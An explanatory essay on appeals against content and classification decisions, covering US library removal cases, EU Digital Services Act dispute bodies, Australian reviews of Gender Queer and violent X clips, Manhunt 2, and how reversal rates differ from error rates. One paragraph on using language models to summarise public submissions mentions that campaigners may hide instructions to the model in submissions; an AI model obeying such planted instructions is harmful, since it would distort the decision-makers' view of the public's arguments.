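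Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan, who wrote the opinion, argued that courts have no workable standard for deciding which removals are forbidden. Two judges who had earlier sided with the readers, he pointed out, disagreed about nine of the 17 books. This is a fair point about judging the merits of books but less persuasive about procedure, since a court can check whether a library followed its own policy without deciding which books are worth reading. Duncan also noted that a disappointed reader can buy the book or borrow it from a friend, which is true of an adult with money but may not be true of a twelve-year-old.

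The U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 8 December 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Little v. Llano County*. It gave no explanation, according to Publishers Weekly's *Supreme Court Denies Petition to Hear Little v. Llano County* (2025). The refusal does not endorse the lower court's ruling, but it leaves it in force in three states. The county's lawyer had asked the justices to wait until other appeals courts had ruled, according to School Library Journal's *Supreme Court Will Not Hear Little v. Llano County*.

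Those courts are moving toward similar results through different reasoning. In 2024, the Eighth Circuit rejected Iowa's argument that school library decisions are government speech (Education Week, 2024). In April 2026, a panel of the same court lifted two injunctions against Iowa's school book law, and Little Village reports that the judges cited the Llano decision. The panel treated the selection of school library books as school-sponsored speech, which a legislature may regulate for educational reasons. Publishers and students then asked the full court to rehear the cases (Publishers Weekly, 2026).

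Publishers and authors may have a stronger claim than readers, because they can argue that the state is restricting their own speech. In *Penguin Random House LLC v. Gibson* (2025), a district judge ruled against the state of Florida in a case brought by plaintiffs including six publishers, the Authors Guild, five named authors and two parents. The appeal was still undecided in late August 2026 (Jensen, 2026, *The Court Case in Oregon That Could Have Book Censorship Repercussions*). Librarians are in a weak position despite their expertise. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their jobs, which probably covers choosing books.

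| | What they may lose | How they can object |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Sales and readers | Named in Australian law; can sue in the United States |
| Author | Readers and reputation | Has sued alongside publishers in Florida |
| Reader | Access to the book | No free speech claim over removals in the Fifth Circuit |
| Parent | A say in a child's reading | Formal challenge in Texas and Florida; has also sued against removals |
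| Librarian | Professional judgement, perhaps a job | Mostly through the library's own review process |

In Texas, one resident's challenge under SB 13 takes a book away from students at once. But a student who wants it back has no First Amendment claim, because the Fifth Circuit overruled an earlier decision that had let students contest removals from school libraries.

### Evidence that only the other side holds

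The stated reason for a decision may not be the real one. Llano officials testified that the library had removed the books by routine weeding, using a checklist for books that are misleading, damaged, outdated, trivial, seldom borrowed or available elsewhere. The readers said that county officials had ordered the removals after complaints. The district judge heard seven witnesses over two days and believed the readers. Even the appeals judges who ruled against them accepted that the county commissioners had given the order. Without witnesses, the readers could have challenged only the checklist. In October 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, ruled that lawyers may question school board members under oath about library removals, reasoning that the members had acted as administrators, not legislators (Waagmeester, 2026, *School board members can be deposed for removing library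 books*).

Users of platforms have no comparable way to get evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act, has to ask the platform for the disputed content. If the platform does not supply it within 30 days, the centre may rule for the user in a *default decision*. Of the centre's 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, 7,378 were default decisions, according to its *Transparency Report*.

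| Dispute | Decisions | Decided on the content |
|---|---|---|
| Platform left up a post that someone reported | over 3,200 | about 2,100, or two thirds |
| Platform removed the user's post | nearly 1,800 | nearly 600, or one third |
| Platform suspended the account | roughly 5,200 | fewer than 150, or about 3% |

The Centre does not publish a total for account decisions, so the 5,200 is what remains after subtracting the other two groups. Part of the pattern arises because the Centre can follow the link to a reported post that is still online, whereas a suspended user's posts are usually visible only to the platform, so the people who have lost most are the least able to get a decision on the merits.

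In some account cases, the platforms told the Centre that they could not find the content, although the user had supplied the agreed details. In others, they sent something of little use, such as the profile's short biography, or argued that repeated posting of possible violations falls outside Article 21. Some of the difficulty may be genuine, because the Centre asks for the last post that broke the rules, and one post explains little if the platform closed the account for strikes accumulated over a year. Sending the whole record of strikes would solve this, and a company needs that record anyway to tell users why it closed their accounts.

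Winning by default may change nothing for the user. The decision isn't binding, and platforms do not consistently tell the Centre whether they have carried its decisions out. Even where the Centre had seen the content, it knew of only a handful of decisions that platforms had implemented, out of more than 1,000 it had sent them in disputes brought by three civil society groups. A default decision is even easier to ignore because it contains no finding about the post that could persuade anyone at the company, and it doesn't tell the user what the accusation was.

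A court can enforce a default judgment, so defendants have good reason to turn up. If a platform withholds a post from the Centre, it may have to pay a fee, but the user's account stays closed.

Making every default decision binding would be a mistake, though. In the few account cases it could examine, the Centre sided with the platform about two times in three, so automatic restoration might bring back many accounts that deserved to be removed. The man who threatened the journalist could have regained his 70,000 followers because of a lost file. A regulator could instead fine platforms for each missing file and reserve automatic restoration for accounts not accused of endangering anyone. The process can work when platforms provide the evidence. After removing a Romanian user's account over a post it judged to be hate speech, TikTok gave the Centre the post. The Centre found that the post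 degraded nobody from a protected group, and TikTok carried out the decision.

### How much should the reasons reveal?

Platforms have good reasons to explain less. A spammer who learns that one web address triggered the removal will use another. A harasser given full reasons for the removal of a threat may learn who reported him, and the Oversight Board left details out of the Instagram ruling to protect the journalist. The Digital Services Act allows for both problems. It exempts bulk deceptive advertising from the duty to give reasons, and it requires a platform to name the person who reported a post only where strictly necessary.

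Secrecy hinders spammers mostly by hiding how the platform found a post. An honest user mainly needs to know which post, passage and rule were involved, and these details tell a spammer little because he usually knows what he posted. Withholding them also protects the filter less than it seems to, because a spammer can test it. Suppose the filter misses adverts disguised above a certain level. By posting test copies and seeing which ones survive, he can halve the range of possible levels each time, so ten tests narrow it to about a thousandth (1/2^10). Real filters are less predictable, and the platform may ban his test accounts, but he can open more, while a shopkeeper with one account cannot experiment.

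When the evidence and the method of detection are the same thing, a platform cannot disclose one without revealing the other. If it closes forty accounts because they share a payment card, telling the users about the link would teach fraudsters to use separate cards. British courts face a similar problem with secret evidence in terrorism cases. A *special advocate*, a lawyer with clearance to see the evidence, argues for the person affected without disclosing it. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), the House of Lords held that the person must still learn enough about the allegations to give that lawyer effective instructions. A dispute body could work in much the same way, with its reviewers seeing the full file while the user gets the gist, but platforms would first have to start sending it the files.

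### An answer that someone has to consider

An appeal made only by pressing a button gives the reviewer no new information. The Oversight Board observes that an appeal is ineffective if the company repeats the same automated process with the same inputs. The Board wants users to be able to give written reasons and suggests that companies explore labels such as "satire" or "news reporting". In the case of the street attack clip, a sentence from the uploader would point the reviewer to the caption, which the fingerprint match did not include.

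Someone then has to consider the answer, and the dispute over *Gender Queer* shows how this can go wrong. The book is Maia Kobabe's memoir of coming to identify as nonbinary and asexual. In April 2023 Australia's Classification Board rated it Unrestricted, with advice that it was not recommended for readers under 15. Gaynor took the matter to the Review Board, which decides such cases afresh. He objected mainly to one panel, drawn in the style of an ancient Greek vase, that shows a sexual encounter between an older and a younger male. He said the younger figure was a child. A majority of the Review Board kept the rating.

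The Review Board had invited the public to write in. It reported that those who wanted the book restricted had "overwhelmingly" made statements it considered broadly anti-LGBTQIA+. It gave these statements little weight, on the ground that the people making them showed little sign of having read the book.

Gaynor went to the Federal Court. In *Gaynor v Minister for Communications* (2024), Justice Jackman went through 837 pages of public submissions. He counted 611 submissions from about 9,000 people, and 576 of the submissions opposed the rating. Even on a generous reading, which the government's lawyers accepted, the label fitted only 66 of those 576, or about 11.5%. The main complaint was that the book tolerated or promoted paedophilia. Jackman concluded that the majority "cannot have read and understood the public submissions".

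The government replied that the law did not require the Review Board to consider these submissions. Jackman did not need to settle that, because the board had treated the submissions as relevant by giving them some weight, and it then had a duty not to ignore, overlook or misunderstand them. The government also argued that the label made no difference, since the board's real ground was that the writers had not engaged with the book. Jackman thought the board could have got that impression from a glance at how short many of the submissions were.

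Jackman found another error in how the board handled a letter from Lesley-anne Ey, a lecturer in child protection. Ey had argued that the younger figure was a child of about 12, and the board had considered this and disagreed. Jackman found the disagreement surprising but not unlawful. Ey had also objected that the panel showed a teacher with his student, which she said would be wrong even between adults, and the board had apparently missed that this was a separate point. Jackman quashed the decision and ordered a new review, without ruling on how the book should be classified. Gaynor nevertheless told the news agency AAP that every library and bookshop now had to remove the book (*Conservative in court win over book classification*).

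Three new members reviewed the book in 2025 and unanimously gave it the same rating as before. They read all 837 pages. They counted about 526 submissions, compared with the court's 611, perhaps because they treated 82 identical petition emails as one. They noted that about 50 writers had apparently pasted their concerns from an email by Gaynor, and declined to treat the writers as representative of the wider community. They also answered Ey's overlooked point about a teacher and student, which they called conjecture that the image did not support.

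Gaynor had asked to speak to the new panel, but the members refused because they thought the written material made the issues clear. The Classification Review Board reasoned similarly in a 2026 case brought by X Corp over a film that appears to show the aftermath of the Bondi mass shooting, holding that the company knew the issues and had had enough opportunity to be heard. A written exchange can be enough if the person knows which points are in doubt, but it works less well when the reviewers have a question they cannot answer from the papers.

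Gaynor's lawsuit did not change the rating, but it got him a decision that addressed his side's arguments, which is the most that a duty to consider can guarantee.

### When a model summarises the submissions

If the first panel had asked a language model for a one-page summary of the 837 pages, and the model had written "overwhelmingly" in the same place, the board would have made the same mistake, and blaming the software would probably not have saved the decision. The High Court of Australia ruled on a similar failure by human summarizers in *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986). A mining company had told the government that a report on an Aboriginal land claim misjudged the location of a uranium deposit. Officials left this out of their summary, and the minister decided without knowing of it. The court held the decision invalid. A minister may rely on a summary, but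 if it omits a material fact the minister must consider, the minister has not considered that fact.

Checking a sample of submissions would catch some errors and miss others. If a member of the *Gender Queer* panel had read 20 randomly chosen opposing submissions, about two would have fitted the label, enough to show that "overwhelmingly" was wrong. An argument that appears in only one submission is much easier to miss, because a random 20 out of 611 would include that submission about 3% of the time. Asking a model for the main themes makes the problem worse, because an argument that only one person makes is not a main theme, however good it is.

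A safer design would have the model list every distinct argument, however rare, with links to the passages that make it. Board members could then read those passages and answer each argument in their reasons. Software can also group copies of a petition, so that 82 identical emails do not obscure one letter, but it has to keep anything a writer has added to the standard text. Someone should check for submissions that fit none of the listed arguments, and for hidden instructions to the model, which a campaigner may add if they know software will read the submissions. The board should also publish its reasons and keep the submissions available. Gaynor could prove that the first panel had misread the submissions only because a judge could compare them with the panel's reasons.

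## Appeals: what they correct and what their numbers show

After the Federal Court quashed the first *Gender Queer* decision, a new panel read the book and rated it from scratch. Some appeal bodies always decide from scratch, while others ask only whether the first decision was clearly wrong. Appeals also differ in who hears them, how long they take, what they cost, whether the result is binding and whether the reviewers publish their reasons. These differences affect how many people appeal and how many of them win. If 60% of appeals succeed in one system and 10% in another, we can't tell from that which system made more mistakes in its first decisions.

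### The X Corp case

In 2025 a man stabbed Iryna Zarutska to death on a train in Charlotte, North Carolina. A security camera recorded the attack, and a 28-second clip of it, with the knife blurred, spread on X and elsewhere. Australia's Classification Board refused to classify the clip on 16 September. According to eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, nobody may legally host, share or access material refused classification in Australia. The regulator first gave platforms a chance to remove the footage voluntarily, then sent removal notices to X and Meta, which could comply by blocking the footage for Australian users.

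X Corp, the company that runs X, asked the Review Board for a new decision. On 5 December, 80 days after the refusal, a three-member panel rated the clip R18+ by majority, so adults could legally watch it. The Classification Review Board's *Review of Classification Board’s decision to classify the film eSafety INV-2025-05242 (28”)* (2025) sets out the majority and minority opinions.

Under the Australian code, a board must refuse a film that offends the standards of reasonable adults so badly that it should have no rating at all, or that promotes, incites or instructs in crime or violence. The guidelines are more specific. To justify a refusal, a depiction of violence has to be "gratuitous, exploitative or offensive", and it also has to meet one of two thresholds:

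- for violence of any kind, a very high impact, or depictions that are excessively frequent, prolonged or detailed;
- for cruelty or real violence, a high impact, or depictions that are very detailed.

A real killing therefore reaches the threshold more easily than a staged one.

X argued that high impact was not enough and that the film also had to show the violence in a gratuitous, exploitative or offensive way. It cited a 1998 Australian case to argue that depicting a crime does not amount to promoting it. It also said that the footage had set off a wide debate about violence against women, mental health and crime policy, and that on 3 October North Carolina's legislature had passed "Iryna's Law", which changed the state's criminal justice system. The eSafety Commissioner replied that people could hold this debate without watching an entire murder. Whoever prepared the clip could have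 stopped it before the attack or blurred more of it. The blur lifts once the attack is over, and viewers see the victim lose consciousness.

The majority found the clip's impact high but not very high, because it was short, the camera was some distance away, the blur hid the wounds and there were no close-ups or replays. Since the violence was real, high impact met the threshold, and the decision depended on whether the depiction was gratuitous, exploitative or offensive. The majority thought it was a factual record of a significant event, made by a camera that happened to be there. It warned that a more detailed version, or one with sound effects or commentary, might still be refused. It also declined to count the risk that children would see the clip online, since refusing adult material for that reason "would make the R18+ classification meaningless".

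The minority agreed that the attack was not excessively frequent, prolonged or detailed. But it found the impact very high because the attack was brutal and viewers slowly realise that they are watching someone die. It called the clip "something that cannot be unseen". The blur hid the knife but not the stabbing. Releasing security footage of people without their consent could itself be exploitative, and nobody had to watch the clip to understand the crime or the law that followed.

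Both sides described the 28 seconds of footage in much the same way. They disagreed about how to apply the words "very high" and "gratuitous", and more evidence could not have settled that. The minority's argument that people didn't need to see the footage to discuss the event is too broad. The same is true of most events, so the argument would also justify removing a good deal of war reporting. The majority gave too much weight to the fact that a security camera records without a motive, because somebody still chose which 28 seconds to publish.

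That day the Review Board also overturned the refusal of two other clips of killings. One was a five-second film of the shooting of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist. X had compared it with the Zapruder film of President Kennedy's assassination. In the Classification Review Board's *Review of Classification Board’s decision to classify the film eSafety INV-2025-05226 (5”)* (2025), the minority answered that a film released so soon after the event could not yet be considered historically significant. By that standard new footage can never qualify, and a ban imposed in the first week may keep the public from finding out whether the footage would have become significant.

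### Starting afresh or deferring to the first decision

X lost its next case in May 2026, when the Classification Review Board voted two to one to refuse classification to footage of the aftermath of the Bondi mass shooting, with the third member preferring R18+. The Review Board explained that it had to conduct a fresh review, which meant deciding the matter anew without presuming that the Classification Board had been right. It also held that its own earlier decisions deserved only limited weight, because each film has its own content and context.

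A fresh review lets a board correct a poor judgement as well as a plain mistake, but it makes the next decision harder to predict. In December the majority thought the lack of editing softened the train clip's impact, but in May the majority thought it made the Bondi footage rawer and so increased its impact. Each view may be right for its own film. The Bondi camera lingered close to identifiable victims, and the panel pointed out that the event was recent and Australian and that the footage showed far more detail. But a platform assessing a third clip still can't tell whether a lack of editing will raise or lower its impact. New terms on the Classification Review Board began on 6 December 2025, the day after the train decision, and only one of the six current members had been on the board immediately before. Anyone can compare the two rulings because the board publishes its reasons.

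The American film industry requires its appeals board to defer to the original raters. Producers can appeal a rating to this board, whose members come largely from studios and cinema companies. The board can overturn the rating only if two thirds of those voting find it clearly erroneous. A member who would have preferred a PG-13 should therefore still vote to keep an R that the raters could reasonably have chosen.

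The two-thirds rule by itself prevents many arbitrary reversals, but it also leaves more mistakes in place. Suppose a board has seven members who vote independently. In a case so close that each member is equally likely to vote either way, a simple majority overturns the first decision half the time. A two-thirds majority, which takes five votes, overturns it only 23% of the time. If the first decision is wrong and each member has a 70% chance of seeing that, a simple majority corrects it 87% of the time and a two-thirds majority only 65%. Deference to the first decision gives the parties more certainty, but it suits an advisory rating better than a ban, because a producer can avoid the rating by releasing the film unrated.

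### Manhunt 2 and the meaning of harm

The British dispute over *Manhunt 2*, a violent video game by the American company Rockstar, went through three kinds of review. The BBFC refused to classify the game in 2007, so no shop could legally sell it. According to the law firm CMS's *The BBFC bans a video game*, the board objected to the game's "unremitting bleakness and callousness of tone" and thought that cutting particular scenes would not help. Its previous refusal of a game, *Carmageddon* in 1997, had been overturned on appeal. The board also rejected a modified version of *Manhunt 2*.

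Rockstar appealed to the Video Appeals Committee, an independent tribunal. On 10 December 2007 the committee voted four to three that the game could have a certificate. The BBFC asked the High Court to intervene, and on 21 December a judge allowed the case to proceed, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

Both sides agreed that the game was unsuitable for children but disagreed about how the Video Recordings Act protects children who get hold of an adult game anyway. The committee had looked for actual harm. In January 2008 Mr Justice Mitting agreed with the BBFC that the Act also covers potential harm, according to GameSpot's *Manhunt 2 UK release in peril again*. 5RB's case summary, *R (on the application of British Board of Film Classification) v Video* (2008), describes the committee's error as a misdirection, meaning that it had applied the wrong legal test. The committee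 had to decide again using the correct test, and it reached the same result by the same four votes to three.

The BBFC then gave the game an 18 certificate. The board explained in *VAC allow appeal on Manhunt 2* that its lawyers saw no realistic basis for another challenge. It was still unhappy, and a spokesman told TechRadar that the board had spent a long time examining the game and knew it better than the committee did. This is a good argument for giving the first reviewers some deference, because they may have played a game for days while an appeal panel sees excerpts. The argument is weaker when both have seen all of the material, as with a 28-second clip.

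Four votes out of seven would not have been enough under the American rule, so *Manhunt 2* would have stayed banned both times. The BBFC lost, but it told the trade magazine MCV, in *The BBFC on Manhunt 2*, that it now had a clearer harm test for every later film and game and no longer had to show a "devastating effect". An appeal can change a rule as well as a rating, as the appeal over the card game *Balatro* later did in Europe.

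British law required the committee to consider children who might see adult material despite its rating, but the majority in the Australian X Corp case thought that considering those children would defeat the purpose of an adult rating. On a platform with weak age checks, the British approach would justify many more removals.

### Time and money

Of the 80 days in the X Corp case, X took the first 27 to apply, which was within the 30-day limit. The panel met 15 days later and gave its decision 38 days after that. Australian Classification tells applicants that a review may take up to 20 days, or 40 in some cases, not counting the time needed to arrange a meeting.

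Removal is much faster than review. eSafety's *LOG 148 Document Set* (2026) includes a September 2025 notice that gave a company 24 hours to take down seven instances of violent material from its service. The material only had to be *likely* to be refused classification. Speed is reasonable when real killings are appearing in children's feeds. But X wanted Australians to be able to follow the political debate with the footage in front of them, and that debate had already produced a law in North Carolina ten days before X applied for the review. If the clip lost half its news value each week, almost none was left by 5 December.

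Short deadlines can also hurt the person appealing. X applied about two weeks late in the Bondi case, and the Review Board accepted the application partly because the company could not access the film for some of the 30 days. A time limit should start when the person can see the content in dispute.

Applicants pay A$10,000 for an Australian review. Each review costs A$17,836 to carry out, according to the Department of Infrastructure, Transport, Regional Development, Communications, Sport and the Arts' *Cost Recovery Implementation Statement*, and the government covers the rest to give people access to justice. It keeps the fee high enough to discourage vexatious applications, which could delay a film's release and cause its distributor financial hardship. That concern is sensible when a stranger objects to somebody else's film, but it doesn't apply when people appeal against the refusal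 of their own work, because any delay hurts only them. The fee was trivial for X, but an ordinary user who had posted the same clip would probably have given up. Australian Classification's *Application for a Waiver of Fees* (2025) lets people ask for an exemption. New Zealand also charges a fee and sets a limit of 30 working days, according to the Classification Office's *Applying to have a classification decision reviewed*.

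Few people use the Australian procedure. The Classification Review Board's *Review decisions* lists 17 reviews from 2021 to 2025. In the year to June 2025 there were two, *Gladiator II* and *Gender Queer*, and both works kept their ratings. The Classification Board and Classification Review Board's *Annual Reports 2024–25* adds that the *Gender Queer* review missed its statutory deadline. The next three decisions were the X Corp reversals of 5 December, which all came from one company and involved similar clips. The success rate went from 0% to 100% within a few months, but with so few cases, we can infer almost nothing from these percentages about the Classification Board's accuracy.

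### What the European figures count

European platforms have the opposite problem, with so many appeals that hardly anyone can examine the individual cases behind the totals. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested through the companies' own complaint systems, or almost 50 million.

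Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* gives a higher, later figure, based on the reports that very large platforms filed for the second half of 2025. Companies that disclosed their results had decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed 17.7 million decisions, or 39.1%. Google Search accounted for another 17.8 million complaints, but Google did not disclose their outcomes, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 28%, if Google rejected them all, to 56%, if it accepted them all. The apparent increase from 30% to 39% may therefore come partly from which companies disclosed their results.

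The rates also vary widely between services. YouTube reversed 9.6% of the decisions that users contested, Snapchat 11.8%, TikTok 46.2%, Amazon 67.1% and the clothing seller SHEIN 93.5%. A higher rate does not necessarily mean that a service makes more mistakes. A shop may take down a product because a safety document is missing and restore it when the seller sends the document. The shop would count that as a reversal even though its first decision was correct on the information it had.

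Users took very few disputes to the outside bodies, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. In the same half-year these bodies decided 7,770 disputes, and Maynard calculates that 85.5% went against the platform. The Commission had reported 52% for closed disputes in the first half of 2025. The higher figure does not necessarily mean that platforms got much worse, because the two figures may treat default decisions differently. The user wins these decisions because the platform did not supply the content. At Appeals Centre Europe, the reversal rate was 88% with default decisions counted as reversals, and 59% for disputes where the Centre saw the content. The 85.5% probably includes many default decisions too.

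Appeals Centre Europe's 59% is an average across very different disputes, based on 2,907 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. The table gives the rates the Centre reported, including those for some of the larger policy areas.

| Dispute, where the Centre saw the content | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---|
| **Content left up, all policies** | **63%** |
| Reported as hate speech | 70% |
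| Reported as misinformation | 31% |
| **Content removed, all policies** | **52%** |
| Restricted goods and services | 65% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 48% |
| **Account suspended** | **35%** |

Reported hate speech that platforms had left up made up nearly half of these decisions, so the 59% depends heavily on one kind of dispute. If the three main groups had been equally large, the average would have been 50%, with no change in how disputes were judged. Organised complainants also affect the result. Three civil society groups brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,150 disputes about content left up and won 68% of them, which implies that everyone else won about 58%. Groups that know the rules can choose strong cases, so their disputes are useful for finding a platform's weak spots but don't represent everything it left up.

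The Centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision, ranging from two weeks to three months. In Australia, X waited 53 days after applying. The European process compares rather well on speed, given that it handles thousands of cases.

Another dispute body, User Rights in Berlin, reports that it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives a rate of 72.1% for cases with a substantive legal review. Some of these authors work for User Rights and have an interest in showing that the system is useful, but they also report that users who win against some platforms seldom get anything. At TikTok, 69% of complainants got what they had asked for, such as the restoration of a post or the removal of one they had reported. At Meta's platforms, fewer than 7% did. Platforms need not obey the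 rulings, so a user's chances depend more on the company than on the strength of her case.

User Rights sends the complainant's explanation to the platform, which can reverse its decision before any ruling. This happened in 35.8% of completed cases, though the share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. These reversals help users, who get their posts back sooner, but they don't necessarily show that the original decision was wrong, because a company may find it cheaper to restore a harmless post than to defend its removal.

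### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

A *reversal rate* is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewers change. An *error rate* is the share of all decisions that are wrong under the rules applied. The two rates can differ greatly because the decisions people appeal are not a random sample of all decisions.

Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 5% of the removals are wrong. People whose posts did not break the rules are more likely to object, so say 10% of them appeal, compared with 0.5% of those whose posts did break them. A reviewer then decides every appeal correctly.

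| | Wrongly removed | Rightly removed | All removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Appeals | 5,000 | 4,750 | 9,750 |
| Reversals | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Never appealed | 45,000 | 945,250 | 990,250 |

The reviewer reverses 5,000 of 9,750 appealed decisions, or 51%. The platform's error rate across all its decisions is 5%, but a newspaper might misread the reversal rate and report that the platform gets half its decisions wrong. The company could truthfully say that it has corrected every mistake brought to its attention, even though 45,000 people have still wrongly lost their posts.

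In general, if *e* is the error rate, *a* the share of wrongly removed posts that lead to an appeal and *b* the share of rightly removed posts that do, a perfect reviewer's reversal rate is

e × a / (e × a + (1 − e) × b).

Now only *b* changes. The platform adds a one-tap appeal button, and 2% of the people whose posts did break the rules appeal. They file 19,000 appeals instead of 4,750. The reviewer still reverses 5,000 decisions, but out of 24,000 appeals, so the reversal rate drops from 51% to 21%. The removals are as accurate as before, so it would be wrong for a company to present the drop as progress or for a critic to present the earlier rate as a scandal.

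Real reviewers also make mistakes, which can make a platform look better. If the reviewer in the original example misses one wrongful removal in five, there are only 4,000 reversals and the rate falls to 41%. YouTube's 9.6% could mean that its first decisions are good, that its users file many hopeless appeals, or that its reviewers rarely admit mistakes.

Unlike the reversal rate, the number of reversals can give a minimum for the number of mistakes. If the reviewers were usually right and few cases depended on new documents, the almost 50 million reversals in Europe represent tens of millions of mistakes. That figure leaves out mistakes that nobody contested and those that the reviewers upheld. To estimate the error rate, someone has to review a random sample of all decisions, including those that nobody appealed.

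### The people who never appeal

Platforms sometimes treat a small number of appeals as a sign that users are content, and there is some truth in this. A spammer knows why the platform removed his advert and posts another instead of appealing. Someone who loses a throwaway joke may not care enough to spend five minutes on a form. Clear reasons can also reduce appeals by persuading people that a decision was right.

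But people also stay silent because they don't know they can appeal, or don't expect it to help. Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms have made no progress in telling users about the outside bodies, despite a clear legal duty to do so. A network of these bodies asked TikTok for better signposting in July 2025. TikTok expected to make changes by the end of the year, but did not answer a follow-up in December. Pinterest users brought only eight eligible disputes in about seven months. Pinterest is smaller than Facebook, but very likely more than eight of its users had a reasonable complaint.

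The Centre's growth is better evidence that obstacles keep people from bringing disputes. It received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, after opening its procedure to Instagram users in May 2025 and to people with suspended accounts in June. Suspensions quickly became its largest category of dispute. Platforms had already been closing accounts, but people now had somewhere to dispute the closures. Publicity and campaign groups also contributed to the increase, so it doesn't show exactly how many people the earlier limits had kept out.

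A platform could settle much of this with an experiment. It could send a short message to a random sample of users who had not appealed, giving the reasons for the decision and a simple way to contest it. If most of them had accepted the decision, few would respond and most of those who did would lose. If obstacles had kept them away, many would appeal and a fair number would win. The platform could also review the cases of users who still did not respond, since people who have lost trust in the company may ignore the message.

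Like the cinema owners in *Freedman*, people who lose a single post often have too little at stake to fight for it. A thousand people who each lose a minor post may never appeal, even though their combined loss is greater than that of a single business owner who does. Appeals are therefore better at finding mistakes that seriously harm one person than small mistakes that affect many people.

### Penalties for unfounded complaints

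Free appeals attract some people who complain about everything and have no case. Their complaints take up reviewers' time and delay other appeals. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act deals with people who frequently submit *manifestly unfounded* complaints, meaning complaints that are obviously without merit. After warning them, a platform must stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period. The same applies to people who keep sending baseless reports about others.

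Platforms imposed 1.65 million such suspensions for complaints in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard, and only 438 for reports. The gap is so large that regulators should ask whether companies apply the same standard to uploaders and to the people who report them. YouTube imposed about 1.52 million of the suspensions for complaints, or roughly one for every five of the 7 million complaints it decided in that period, perhaps because it attracts an unusual number of spammers who appeal automatically.

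A well-founded appeal can still lose. Rockstar would have lost if one member of the Video Appeals Committee had voted differently, but its case would not have been frivolous. The risk of losing valid appeals is greatest for people whose work automated systems often misread, such as a journalist who covers wars. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 20 of her videos, she appeals every time, and the reviewers miss one mistake in five. She can expect to lose four valid appeals, so if the platform suspended people after three lost appeals, it would probably suspend her.

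Article 23 partly guards against this. The platform must consider both the number and the proportion of a person's complaints that were manifestly unfounded, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. The journalist's 16 successful appeals should protect her. A platform could also have a second reviewer confirm that a complaint was manifestly unfounded before counting it towards a suspension.

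Even with these faults, a penalty for misuse is fairer than a high fee. The Australian fee keeps out people who can't pay, including those with valid appeals, while a well-run penalty affects only people who have repeatedly wasted the reviewers' time. A suspended user can still take a dispute to an outside body, but only if she knows such bodies exist.

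## Override: who may replace a machine's decision

Hardly anyone appeals when a game's age rating is too low. The developer gets a wider audience, and a parent who notices the mistake will probably just delete the game. Someone with authority over the rating can still override it without a complaint. An official who checks ratings can also raise one as easily as lower it.

It matters whether a person steps in before or after the decision takes effect. Under one Australian scheme for computer games, a trained assessor only recommends a rating, and the Classification Board may accept, vary or reject it. An approved rating tool, by contrast, issues a rating that takes effect at once and stays in force until someone replaces it. If officials fall behind, games under the assessor scheme have to wait, while a tool's mistakes remain in force. According to the Classification Board (2025), the assessor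 scheme handled three games in 2024–25, down from 37 the year before, because companies had moved to accredited classifiers, whose ratings need no approval.

Some human approval exists only in name. A reviewer who signs off 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each, and may see only the machine's summary of the content. Another reviewer may have plenty of time but no real power to refuse, because a manager expects the result to stand. Both approve nearly everything, but so does a careful reviewer who works with a very good machine, so the approval records of all three look the same. The BBFC's officers can overrule their AI tool, but the errors they can catch depend on how much of each title they watch.

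### Australia: software with the Board's authority

Australian law treats the decisions of approved classification tools as the Board's own, including the most severe one, refusing classification. In 2024–25 the IARC tool, which converts a developer's questionnaire answers into a rating, refused classification to 605 games, while the Board itself refused it to one.

The Board may revoke a tool's decision if it would have given the work a different rating, or if it considers the *consumer advice* (the short warning beside the rating) misleading, incorrect or grossly inadequate. It must then replace the tool's decision with its own. Because the test is what the Board would have decided, this is a fresh review. For IARC ratings, the Board has delegated this power to government staff it has trained.

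Accredited classifiers are people who have passed a government course and exam. Before revoking one of their ratings, the Board's director must by law send them the grounds in writing and allow seven days for a reply. They may not rate anything likely to be refused classification, a limit that evidently doesn't apply to the IARC tool.

The Board cannot change one group of ratings, all of them made by people. A streaming service may reuse the rating that a television broadcaster gave a film or series. The law treats the reused rating as a decision of the Board but gives the Board no power to revoke it. Companies notified 1,299 such ratings in 2024–25, mostly for the launch of HBO Max in Australia, up from 21 the year before. Only the Review Board can change them, and it reviewed none. If a broadcaster rates a film too low, someone has to appeal to get the rating corrected, but an official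 can correct the same mistake by Netflix's software without waiting for an objection.

The table gives the results of the closer checks in 2024–25. The last column leaves out cases in which the Board or its staff changed only the consumer advice.

| Who or what made the rating | Decisions | Checked closely | Revoked | Age rating changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IARC tool | 394,619 | 4,621 | 3,841 (83%) | 47% of checks |
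| Netflix tool | 2,237 | 46 | 32 (70%) | 22% |
| Spherex tool | 1,110 | 19 | 11 (58%) | 21% |
| Amazon tool | 3,907 | 22 | 7 (32%) | 23% |
| Accredited classifiers | 2,958 | 79 | 49 (62%) | 34% |

Many of these corrections were minor. Of the 3,841 IARC revocations, 49% raised the age rating, 8% lowered it, and 43% kept it but gave new consumer advice. The total gives equal weight to a missing warning about gambling themes and a rating that wrongly allowed a ten-year-old to buy a game.

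The Board lowered eight of Netflix's ratings and raised two, while the other 22 revocations concerned only the advice. In the cases the Board examined, Netflix's software was therefore more often too strict than too lenient. People who override a machine's decision don't always do so to restrict something it let through.

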